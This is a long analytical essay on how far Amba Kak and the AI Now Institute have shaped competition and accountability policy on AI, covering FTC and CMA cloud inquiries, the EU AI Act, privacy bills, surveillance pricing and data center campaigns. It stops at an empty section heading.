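# Amba Kak's influence on AI accountability and competition policy

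## Who is Amba Kak, and what has she argued at the AI Now Institute?

Amba Kak is a lawyer and technology policy researcher who leads the AI Now Institute with Sarah Myers West. The institute, a nonprofit research organization in New York, studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the industry behind it. Kak argues that AI policy should address the power of the companies that build and host AI systems before considering the merits of any one system. Since 2021 she has made this argument to regulators, legislators and governments in the United States and Europe. It is hard to judge whether her argument has changed what they do, partly because she seldom writes alone. She wrote most of the texts that set out her views with Myers West, and other staff speak for the institute on some of its best-known positions.

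### From net neutrality to the AI Now Institute

Kak studied law in India and then at Oxford, where she was a Rhodes scholar and also earned a master's degree in the social science of the internet. According to the AI Now Institute's biography, she advised India's telecommunications regulator on its rules for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. She then worked as a policy adviser at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The net neutrality dispute is about companies that own a network other businesses need, and Kak raises a similar concern throughout her later writing on AI.

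Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. Kak joined in September 2019 as director of global policy and programs, according to *AI Now Institute*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch.

In November 2021, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Lina Khan hired Whittaker, Kak and Myers West to advise the agency, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law. The AI Now Institute announced the move on November 19 as a "government detail", meaning a temporary posting. The FTC's announcement listed Whittaker as senior advisor on AI "to the Chair" and Kak and Myers West as senior advisors on AI. All three joined what the agency called an "informal AI Strategy Group" inside its policy planning office. The announcement gave them no power to open a case or write a rule.

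Whittaker left first, announcing in *A Message from Signal's New President* (meredith-signal, 2022) that she would become president of the encrypted messaging service Signal on September 12, 2022. InfluenceWatch dates Kak's directorship of AI Now to the same month. Kak and Myers West seem to have stayed at the FTC a little longer, since they later recalled that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, came out in their last month there. Myers West was still managing director in April 2023, when she discussed the institute's work on a podcast, Metacast's *The Triforce of Corporate Power in AI* (2023), so she and Kak must have become co-executive directors after the handover.

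The AI Now Institute still listed Whittaker as its chief advisor in November 2026, and Kak has sat on the board of the Signal Foundation since July 2023. The institute left the university in mid-2022. It now takes no money from corporate donors, but InfluenceWatch lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its past funders.

### Tech power

Kak's central argument is about tech power, the hold a few large firms have over AI through their control of computing, data, cloud services, distribution and capital. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) makes this argument most fully.

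The argument in the AI Now Institute's executive summary of the report is roughly that building AI products takes a great deal of behavioral data and compute (the chips, data centers and cloud services needed to train and run AI models). Only a handful of companies have both. Startups therefore rent servers from those companies and mostly compete to be bought by one of them, which makes them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The big companies can also use their control of these scarce resources against rivals. Kak and Myers West cite press reports that Microsoft threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers building possible competitors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They argue that the big AI companies also have a geopolitical advantage, because officials who see them as assets in a race with China want to help them and hesitate to restrain them.

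If this is right, a good deal of AI policy lies in laws that do not mention AI. Data minimization rules, which let a company collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, could shrink the data advantage and make some systems impossible to build. Merger review could stop a company from getting more data by buying other companies. Kak and Myers West also wanted Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills left over from 2021–22, and they opposed any exemption in European law for general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks and built into many products.

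Two years later, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) restated and widened the argument. They wrote that a few firms had shaped AI as a research field from the inside. Around 2012 it became clear that more data and computing power could greatly improve existing algorithms, and the large technology companies, which had plenty of both, moved quickly to hire the talent. "Bigger is better" then became the field's working assumption, which suited the companies best placed to build large systems. On this view, the question is whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Kak made the same point when she told a journalist in 2025 that "all roads lead to big tech", a remark quoted on the AI Now Institute's press page.

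The argument's factual core, that AI developers depend on a few suppliers of computing, is well supported, but its claim that the market has barely changed is weaker. Brennan and colleagues say that the "bench of key players" stayed much the same between 2023 and 2025, but half of the six companies they name (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) are newcomers. The claim holds for OpenAI and Anthropic only if they count as extensions of their investors. Brennan and colleagues also treat OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser, made while a court was weighing remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly, as a sign that AI startups cannot reach users without Big Tech. But ChatGPT had an enormous audience before OpenAI owned any browser.

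*Artificial Power* also makes some blunt judgments about the technology and its finances, including that no profitable uses were "even on the horizon". These judgments date from mid-2025, and AI systems and their revenue have grown very quickly since. Brennan and colleagues write that their case stands "whether or not the technology even works well". This is true of their diagnosis, since a useful product can still concentrate power. But the case for their remedy depends more on how well the technology works, because they call for rejecting the industry's current course on large-scale AI, and the public gives up more by doing so as the systems become more useful.

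### Industry capture

Kak and her co-authors argue that existing rules have not dealt with this concentration because of industry capture, in which companies steer public rules, or the expertise behind them, toward their own interests.

Kak and Myers West describe how a company first resists regulation, then, when demands for a ban grow loud enough, announces that it supports regulation and backs a milder measure instead. The main example in the AI Now Institute's summary of the 2023 report is facial recognition in Washington state. Many advocates wanted to forbid police from using it, but the law that passed, with Microsoft's support, required audits and consultation. Kak and Myers West say the industry responded similarly to discrimination. It accepted that biased systems were a problem, then defined bias as a technical fault with a technical fix.

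Kak and Myers West therefore argue that audits should not be the main policy response, even though audits seem an obvious tool for AI accountability. AI accountability means rules that make the companies building or using AI answer for its effects, with the burden of proof on them. Kak and Myers West say that an outside audit leaves someone other than the company to find the harm, and that the growing business of paid auditors had no agreed standards. They would keep audits only alongside firm prohibitions. This position partly revised the institute's own. In 2018, before Kak joined, AI Now had published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, one of the tools that the two criticized in the 2023 report for absorbing too much policy energy.

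People who make the capture argument do not really address one of its weaknesses. If supporting a rule and opposing it both show a company's self-interest, nothing the company does could count against the theory. The Washington case avoids this problem because we can compare what advocates asked for with the much weaker version that legislators passed with a company's backing. A general suspicion of any rule that industry likes can't be checked this way.

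### Safety as the prevention of harm that can be shown

Kak's view of safety follows from the other two arguments. AI systems already help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and researchers have documented errors and discrimination in those uses. The people affected usually cannot opt out and may not know that a system was involved. Kak and Myers West therefore want policy to start with these harms. In 2023 they complained that excitement about AI was drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals". Their priorities differ from those of frontier safety, which is work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with weapons.

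Kak and Myers West want to reverse the burden of proof, so that companies must "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm" before they release a product, much as makers of food and medicine do. They also want lawmakers to ban some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in the workplace, which they consider pseudoscience and an intrusion that no employer should be allowed.

Kak and Myers West justify making companies prove their models safe before release by comparing AI with banking, where particular harms are hard to predict but the consequences can be severe. Frontier safety researchers who worry about loss of control make much the same argument for precaution under uncertainty, and such a rule would cover their concerns too. Their disagreement with the institute is better understood as one about which risks have enough evidence behind them to deserve attention. In November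 2026, the AI Now Institute summarized the position of Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", using established methods of risk assessment as the standard. Kak's own public remarks focus more on companies than on methods.

### Recognition

On September 5, 2024, TIME put Kak on its annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In her entry, *Amba Kak* (2024), Harry Booth called AI Now one of the industry's leading critics and its 2023 report "seminal". He also cited the institute's proposal for a regulator of new AI models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and its work on the climate effects of data centers. Kak told Booth that technology policy is "about understanding power". According to the entry, members of Congress, the White House, the European Commission and the British government listen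 to her. It also mentions her Senate testimony in July 2024 and her seat at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

A place on such a list is good evidence that journalists who follow AI thought readers should know about Kak, but poor evidence that she affected policy. Her entry does not name any law, rule or enforcement decision that she changed, and the list was not designed to measure such effects. Its first edition, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), used "influential" broadly enough to include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the musician Grimes and the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski.

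Kak has since become chair of the steering council of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, and she served on Zohran Mamdani's transition team after New York elected him mayor in 2025. In September 2025, she gave remarks on AI governance before the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, Mayor Mamdani spoke about AI at a public assembly that the AI Now Institute co-hosted.

### What would count as influence

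These posts show that people in power listen to Kak. Four grades of evidence help to keep that apart from stronger claims:

- *Access* means that officials hear her, for example at a hearing or through an advisory post.
- *Citation* means that an official, a court or a public body names her work as a source.
- *Adoption* means that a proposal of hers is in an official text, such as a bill, a regulation or a set of enforcement guidelines.
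- *Outcome* means that something changes in the world as a result: a merger fails, say, or a company stops collecting a kind of data.

Reaching one grade of influence does not guarantee reaching the next. For example, a legislator can quote a witness approvingly and then vote against the witness's position, and a bill can contain a proposal word for word and never get out of committee.

Even when a regulator adopts a policy Kak has argued for, it is rarely possible to say which group persuaded it, or whether any did, because many organizations make the same case. *Artificial Power* thanks about fifty people for contributions and feedback, including staff of the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project and Public Citizen, all of which campaign independently against corporate concentration.

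Officials also tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, and the FTC appointments are a clear case. In 2014, seven years before hiring Kak, Khan co-wrote a paper on market structure and political power with the law professor Zephyr Teachout. Kak and Myers West's 2023 report cites that paper on how large firms protect their position. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of more regulatory emphasis on AI, which fits a chair recruiting for a plan she already had. The FTC work also influenced Kak and Myers West, who wrote that their time in government "helped clarify the path" for their later work. A Vox review, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, credited the practicality of their 2023 report to that experience.

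Critics on the right allege that groups funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, including AI Now, used their influence to place allies in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The Daily Wire made the charge, and InfluenceWatch repeated it. The institute did list Omidyar's foundation among its supporters in 2024, but a common funder does not show that Kak changed anyone's mind at the FTC. If anything, it makes her contribution harder to isolate, because the same money supported several organizations that were giving the same advice. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of her influence. It is stronger evidence if an official credits her by name, or if a proposal that few others were making appears in an official text after she published it.

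## Did competition regulators take up her account of tech power?

Competition regulators in the United States and Britain have described the AI market much as Kak does, but they have not adopted the boldest remedies that the AI Now Institute proposed. FTC staff did not name her or the institute in their two main documents on the subject. The resemblance may also come from FTC chair Lina Khan, who had argued for splitting up powerful platforms before she hired Kak.

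### Why a new AI company may not bring new competition

A company that wants to build and sell a large AI model needs compute, data and a way to reach customers. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), an AI Now Institute paper that Kak did not co-write, focuses on compute. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that companies had spent more than 80 percent of their capital on compute. Most newcomers rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell the software through which many customers first encounter an AI product.

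Renting servers costs so much that a new AI developer usually needs a rich investor, and the cloud companies are the obvious candidates. A cloud company invests, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's servers. The cloud company gains a share in the developer's success, a large, committed customer, and often the right to sell the developer's models. It may also be building rival models. On this account, a new AI company can bring out an excellent product and still leave the same few firms in control of the market.

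Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made this case in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, in December 2023. OpenAI's board had recently dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Kak and her co-authors read the episode as proof of Microsoft's dominance over OpenAI and concluded that "those with the money make the rules".

Microsoft had a strong bargaining position in the episode, but it did not control OpenAI. It had no vote on OpenAI's board and could not prevent Sam Altman's dismissal. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything".

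### The remedies

Vipra and Myers West proposed seven antitrust measures. The most drastic would split companies up. Cloud providers could no longer develop AI models or design chips, and Nvidia would have to either separate its chips from CUDA, the software developers use to program them, or make both work with rival products. The reasoning is that a cloud company with no model of its own has no motive to favor one model over another.

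A milder measure would keep the companies intact but require them to serve every customer on equal terms, as telephone companies must. This is close to net neutrality, the subject of Kak's early work in India. Such a rule is easier to impose than a breakup but harder to enforce, because the provider still has a motive to discriminate and can do so in ways outsiders may not notice, such as making some customers wait longer for scarce chips.

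Vipra and Myers West also wanted regulators to step in early when large technology companies buy AI firms. The FTC had set a precedent by challenging Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia then abandoned in 2022.

Supporters of separation need to explain how AI developers would be funded. If separation also stopped cloud companies from investing in them, they would have to raise many billions of dollars elsewhere, and some might never start.

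### The Federal Trade Commission

In March 2023, the FTC asked for public comments on the cloud computing business, including its effects on AI. On June 29, FTC staff published a post on competition in generative AI. They named data, skilled workers and computing power as the essential inputs, and warned that a company selling both computing power and AI products might favor itself and its partners over newcomers.

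This is largely AI Now's argument, but FTC staff gave more weight to the possibility that open models could help smaller developers compete. They noted that free, openly available image generators had quickly overtaken the commercial ones that inspired them, and that a developer can adapt a finished model on ordinary consumer chips. They also warned that a company might open its technology to attract users and close it later.

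The FTC post doesn't name AI Now, Kak, Myers West or Whittaker, though one of the fifteen contributors it thanks, Varoon Mathur, co-wrote AI Now's 2019 annual report with all three. The visible borrowing is from the post, which Vipra and Myers West quoted in their paper that September to support their own case. An earlier AI Now text with the same title as their paper had come out on June 22, probably too late to affect a post published a week afterward.

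In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

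Staff found much of what the AI Now argument predicts. According to press reports and company statements they collected, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Staff called this "circular spending". One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that it could rent the servers to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

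Some of the terms covered much more than money. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another cloud company valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing equipment AI developers would need. These details come from the companies' private documents, which are much better evidence than an advocate's reading of the news.

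They are still not evidence that competition suffered. FTC staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, and that they would need facts from other companies in the market to judge the effect on competition. The staff also described benefits for the developers, including discounts on compute and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

### How much of the partnerships study can be credited to Kak?

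Kak had access to the FTC as an adviser, but she left more than a year before the study began, and her role does not show what advice she gave about cloud companies. The AI Now Institute also joined a March 2024 submission to the European Commission's consultation on competition and generative AI, according to its list of publications.

AI Now does not appear in the public version of the FTC report, though staff did cite at least one advocacy group, Engine, which represents startups. Journalists have cited Kak more readily. *Silicon Landlords*, an essay in The Nation, quotes at length from her 2023 piece with Myers West and Whittaker. AI Now later cited the FTC report as a source on circular spending.

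For adoption, the seven proposals can be set against what FTC staff wrote in 2023 and 2025:

| Proposal by Vipra and Myers West | What FTC staff did with the subject |
|---|---|
| Stop cloud companies from developing AI models | Described the conflict of interest; proposed no separation |
| Stop cloud companies from designing chips | Described chips designed jointly with AI developers; proposed no separation |
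| Split Nvidia's chips from its software, or require compatibility | Described the cost of switching chips; proposed no rule |
| Make compute providers treat customers equally | Warned that providers could favor partners; proposed no duty |
| Step in early on mergers | Warned that large firms might buy up rivals; studied partnerships without judging their legality |
| Act against anticompetitive conduct, such as bundling | Warned about bundling and promised to enforce existing law |
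| Apply platform rules to marketplaces for AI models | Described what marketplace owners learn about rival models; proposed no rule |

The FTC shared her view of tech power but included none of the proposed new rules in an official text. The measures it came closest to adopting, merger review and action against unfair conduct, were already part of its job.

One small outcome came in July 2024, while the FTC's study was under way, when Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. Reuters reported that it did so to fend off antitrust scrutiny. British and European officials were also looking at the partnership, so the pressure may not have come from the FTC alone, and nothing connects the decision to Kak.

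### Khan's earlier views

The best alternative explanation for the FTC's interest is that Khan, its chair, already held similar views. In a 2019 *Columbia Law Review* article, "The Separation of Platforms and Commerce", she argued that dominant platforms should not be allowed to compete with the businesses that depend on them. The AI Now proposal to separate cloud companies from AI development applies this idea to a new industry. Khan also worked on the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of the large technology companies. The subcommittee's 2020 report covered cloud computing and recommended similar separations.

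The FTC's inquiry into unusual AI partnerships also followed naturally from the agency's earlier work. In September 2021, two months before the AI Now appointments, it published a study of 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had not been required to report. The study had begun in 2020 under Khan's predecessor, Joe Simons. Khan said it showed a need to look for loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

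Kak and her colleagues may still have helped Khan apply these ideas to AI. In May 2023, Khan wrote in the New York Times that "a handful of powerful businesses control the necessary raw materials" for AI tools. She wrote this three weeks after Kak and Myers West published their report on tech power, and about five months after they left the agency. But ChatGPT had just made AI a pressing subject for regulators, who also had practical reasons to start with compute. Vipra told Politico, in *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, that regulators find compute easier to understand than data, and that a chip shortage had made the issue urgent. A statement from Khan or an internal memo could show what the advisers contributed. Without that evidence, it seems more likely that Khan hired people who already shared her view than that they persuaded her of it.

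### The Competition and Markets Authority

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar diagnosis, and it is a useful comparison because Khan did not run it and Kak did not work there. According to a CMA press release, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in April 2024, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns."

Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists the CMA's three concerns: firms that control essential inputs might restrict access to them, powerful companies might use their hold on existing markets to limit customers' choice of AI models, and partnerships might strengthen the companies that already dominate. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same group of firms. It responded with a set of principles for the market but no plan for separation.

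It is hard to say who, if anyone, persuaded the CMA. It opens its update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), by thanking "all the stakeholders" without naming them. Vipra and Myers West cited the authority's first report, from September 2023, within days of its publication, so the institute was again drawing on a regulator's work. The resemblance is better evidence that the diagnosis is plausible than that Kak spread it.

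The CMA then reviewed particular deals and did not block any of them. In September 2024 it cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the startup Inflection. It then decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic fell outside its merger powers, and in March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

These results partly weaken the AI Now account, because the CMA did not believe that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic, which makes it harder to treat Anthropic as an extension of its investors. They also partly support it, since a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that has no legal control over it. If so, early merger enforcement is the wrong tool for these partnerships, and rules on cloud companies' conduct would be more effective.

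The CMA has moved somewhat in that direction. In July 2025, its inquiry into cloud services found that competition was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft under a new digital markets law. The inquiry covered cloud computing in general, including AI.

In the United States, the FTC report appeared on January 17, 2025, three days before a change of president. Andrew Ferguson, who then became chair, had agreed with the report only in part, in a statement that his fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. That August, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance "remains uncertain". But Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Ferguson's FTC was continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covered its cloud and AI businesses.

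### Does competition among AI models undercut the argument?

The most serious objection to the idea that a few firms could own AI is that developers compete fiercely and nobody keeps a lead for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only months. A business that dislikes OpenAI's prices can therefore run a slightly older alternative on any servers it likes.

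The institute answered an earlier version of this objection in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute argued that cheaper models attract more use, which requires more servers. Even free models need servers, and most businesses will rent them from the same cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already offer open models through their marketplaces.

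This is a good reply about compute, but in making it the institute concedes a lot about models. If customers can choose among many good models at falling prices, they are getting much of what competition policy is meant to provide. The institute also argues that cloud companies benefit whether compute is scarce, because they control the supply, or plentiful, because their costs fall. Since the conclusion is the same either way, the argument needs a test other than the supply of compute, such as whether cloud companies can still dictate terms to the developers who rent from them.

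By that test, the largest developers have gained ground since the 2023 essay. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By 2025, the AI Now Institute was describing the relationship as "mutual dependence", in which the OpenAI board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. That November, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. Both deals fit the claim that rivals rent from the same few firms, but they also show those firms competing for customers who can switch providers.

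The argument is stronger for small developers, who have no such leverage. FTC staff quoted a 2023 document in which one cloud company wrote that it was turning away a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts.

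## Did lawmakers and campaign groups take up her proposals?

Lawmakers have put more of Kak's proposals into official texts than competition regulators have. The European Union now has rules for developers of general-purpose models, and some American states and many towns have passed measures on personalized pricing or data centers that resemble what the AI Now Institute asked for. But other groups also wanted most of these measures, and often asked for them first. Congress, however, never passed the privacy bills that Kak supported in her testimony, and in December 2026 it passed a construction law that the institute had urged it to reject.

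### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, attached its main duties to particular uses of AI. A tool for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, so its maker would have to document and test it. A general-purpose model had no particular use, so its developer would have almost no duties, even if another company built the screening tool on top of the model.

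Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues argued against this exemption in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023). Kak and Myers West led the group with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories.

Gebru and colleagues wanted rules for a model's original developer, which they argued was better able to fix faults than the companies using the model. A model can memorize phone numbers or medical documents from its training data, and it will still contain them when a small company turns it into a product. The small company usually cannot see the training data and may not be able to afford thorough tests. If the law applies only to that company, the developer can profit from the product without answering for it. Gebru and colleagues also objected to a clause in a later draft, from the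 Council of the EU, that would have let developers escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions.

The final Act, which became law in 2024, largely meets this central demand. It gives developers of general-purpose models duties that a disclaimer does not remove. They must document how they built their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

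The brief had less success on scope. It asked for a definition wide enough to cover facial recognition and the statistical models that hospitals or welfare offices adapt to their own needs. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies only if it can generate language, images or video, which is close to the narrow scope the brief warned against. The Act also makes testing for severe risks compulsory for only a handful of models. Most other developers must describe their models but don't have to show that they are safe, which falls well short of the burden of proof Kak wants.

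The EU case therefore counts as adoption, but it is hard to credit the brief with much of it. The Council had added language on general-purpose AI the year before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. The brief praised the Council's definition and cited reports that the European Parliament was considering duties for developers. Other organizations were lobbying for similar rules, including the Future of Life Institute (2023), best known for its work on catastrophic risks. The brief probably strengthened a position that was already gaining support after the release of ChatGPT.

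The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by more than a year. For Kak this is arguably the more damaging delay, because those rules cover decisions about jobs and credit, where she thinks the evidence of harm is strongest.

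### Privacy law in Congress

Kak testified to Congress twice, each time on behalf of herself and Myers West. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Kak, 2023), she told a House subcommittee that lawmakers already had many of the tools they needed to regulate AI, and that creating a new framework would mostly help large companies by delaying regulation. She wanted Congress to start with data minimization.

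She reasoned that limiting data also limits the AI systems that depend on it. She pointed to the FTC's case against Amazon, which had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and used them to improve its Alexa assistant. Data minimization also applies whether or not someone has clicked "I agree", which matters at work, for example, where an employee can't easily refuse monitoring. She contrasted the United States with Italy, where the regulator used privacy law to ban ChatGPT temporarily and lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more control over their data.

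In July 2024, Kak's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* for the Senate Commerce Committee gave Google as an example of the data advantage she had described in 2023. The company could train models on data from YouTube, Gmail and Google Drive unless a law stopped it from reusing data for unrelated purposes. She also asked for companies to assess their AI systems before release, despite her doubts about audits.

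Neither of the bills she supported became law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee in 2022 with support from both parties, but the full House never voted on it. Two weeks before Kak testified to the Senate, a House committee canceled its vote on the successor bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, after negotiators removed its provisions on discrimination by algorithms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that many senators at Kak's hearing supported the bill but that Ted Cruz, the Senate committee's senior Republican, did not. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and Cruz became the committee's chair.

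This case shows that Kak had access to lawmakers, but it is little evidence that they took up her proposals. Both bills already contained data minimization rules when she endorsed them, so even if one had passed, that would not have shown that lawmakers had adopted her idea. A 2024 Maryland law comes closest to her proposal. It limits companies to collecting the personal data reasonably necessary for a product or service that the customer requested. Nothing connects that law to her testimony, and privacy groups had been promoting the same rule in the states for years.

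### Surveillance pricing

In February 2025, the AI Now Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project, Towards Justice and other groups published *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages*. Surveillance pricing means setting a person's price, or pay, using data gathered about them. A store might charge more to a shopper whose browsing suggests an urgent need, and a delivery app might offer less to a driver who has accepted low offers before. The groups wanted states to ban both practices. A month before, the FTC had published early findings from its own study of surveillance pricing.

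A Colorado bill of the same year came closest to the groups' proposal because it covered wages as well as prices, but it failed. New York passed a much weaker law in 2025, under which companies may still use personal data to set prices with an algorithm as long as they tell the customer. Kak distrusts this kind of remedy because it relies on customers to notice a warning and shop elsewhere. Maryland went further in 2026 with a ban, but it covers only groceries.

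States have adopted part of the proposal, but the part about wages has had less success than the part about prices, perhaps because shoppers are a larger and less divisive group than gig workers. The report was a joint work by groups that were lobbying states themselves, so one cannot tell how much the AI Now Institute, let alone Kak, influenced the states.

### Data centers

If a few firms control AI partly through computing power, a town can slow them down by refusing a data center, without any new AI law. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published under the AI Now Institute's name on April 1, 2026, is meant for "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centers at the state and local level. The institute calls it a "menu of options", from which campaigners and officials choose the strongest measure that local law and politics allow. Where they cannot stop construction, they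 can set rules on water, energy or air quality, which may be strict enough to stop a project anyway.

State legislators had already begun to turn against data centers. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 98 of 308 bills (32 percent) in an earlier count offered developers new or larger incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 (11 percent) in the 2026 legislatures. The comparison is rough, because the earlier count covered several years and Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the drop in share is probably too large to be explained by how the bills were counted.

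Far fewer bills became law. Bernard counted 47 laws and resolutions by the end of July 2026, of which 16 imposed new regulations and 9 cut existing incentives. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one data center that already had approval.

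Voters were more decisive in November 2026. They rejected new data centers in 46 of 47 local referenda across about thirteen states, according to *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026). *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that at least 17 of the measures that passed were total bans.

### Did AI Now lead the movement or join it?

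The dates suggest AI Now joined a movement that local groups had begun. Some of the bills in Bernard's newer count date from early 2025, more than a year before the toolkit, and many legislatures were finishing their sessions when the toolkit came out. It rates policies that states and towns had already passed or proposed, and the institute consulted experts and community advocates where it found no strong example. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the toolkit credits Public Citizen for the proposal that Congress leave data center permits to the states. In June 2026, Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* described members of Congress rushing to join a revolt that had spread through local communities.

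The toolkit may still have helped campaigns for the November votes, which came seven months after it appeared. A similar ordinance would be weak evidence of this, because the toolkit collected ideas that were already circulating. Stronger evidence would be a town copying the institute's wording or organizers saying they had used the toolkit.

It is also unclear how many of these voters share Kak's concerns about corporate power. Huq attributes their opposition to worries about water, the electricity grid and noise, though he adds that most Americans distrust AI in general. Bernard found almost no objections to AI itself in state bills, even though some activists hold them. Someone can vote against a nearby data center without objecting to one in another state, so the results do not fully support the institute's claim that voters were "rejecting the AI buildout".

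The AI Now Institute has tried to connect these local disputes to its wider argument. In July 2025, as the White House released its AI Action Plan, the institute and more than 90 other organizations backed a rival People's AI Action Plan, which objected to letting technology and oil companies write the rules. On October 19, 2026, at the People's AI Assembly in New York, Mayor Mamdani backed a wider moratorium on data centers. His public support was valuable, but it falls short of adoption because a speech does not bind the city. Mamdani was also already an ally, and Kak had worked on his transition.

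### One national rule or fifty

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides or bars state and local laws on the same subject, could undo much of this. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state and local AI laws. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* (2026), from the Democratic-aligned Center for American Progress Action, argues that the ban would also have blocked local limits on AI data centers.

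On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, which the AI Now Institute had opposed. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to it, and the Republican-led Senate had more reason to listen to them than to the institute.

President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also called for legislation that would. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As of September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon,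 according to St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026).

Supporters of a national rule say that AI products cross state lines, that fifty sets of requirements would be wasteful, and that startups, unlike large companies, can't afford fifty compliance teams. If they are right, state laws could protect the biggest firms from competition, which should trouble anyone who worries about tech power.

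Opponents of preemption usually reply that, without a strong federal law, it would replace state rules with nothing, and the failed privacy bills make that a realistic worry. States can also reduce the burden on small companies by copying one another's definitions or exempting small firms. This reply is stronger against a ten-year ban than against preemption in general. The privacy bill that Kak endorsed in 2023 would have overridden many state privacy laws in exchange for national protections. She seems to accept preemption if Congress offers enough in return. By that standard, whether three years of preemption would be worthwhile depends on the federal rules that come with it.

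### The permitting law of December 2026

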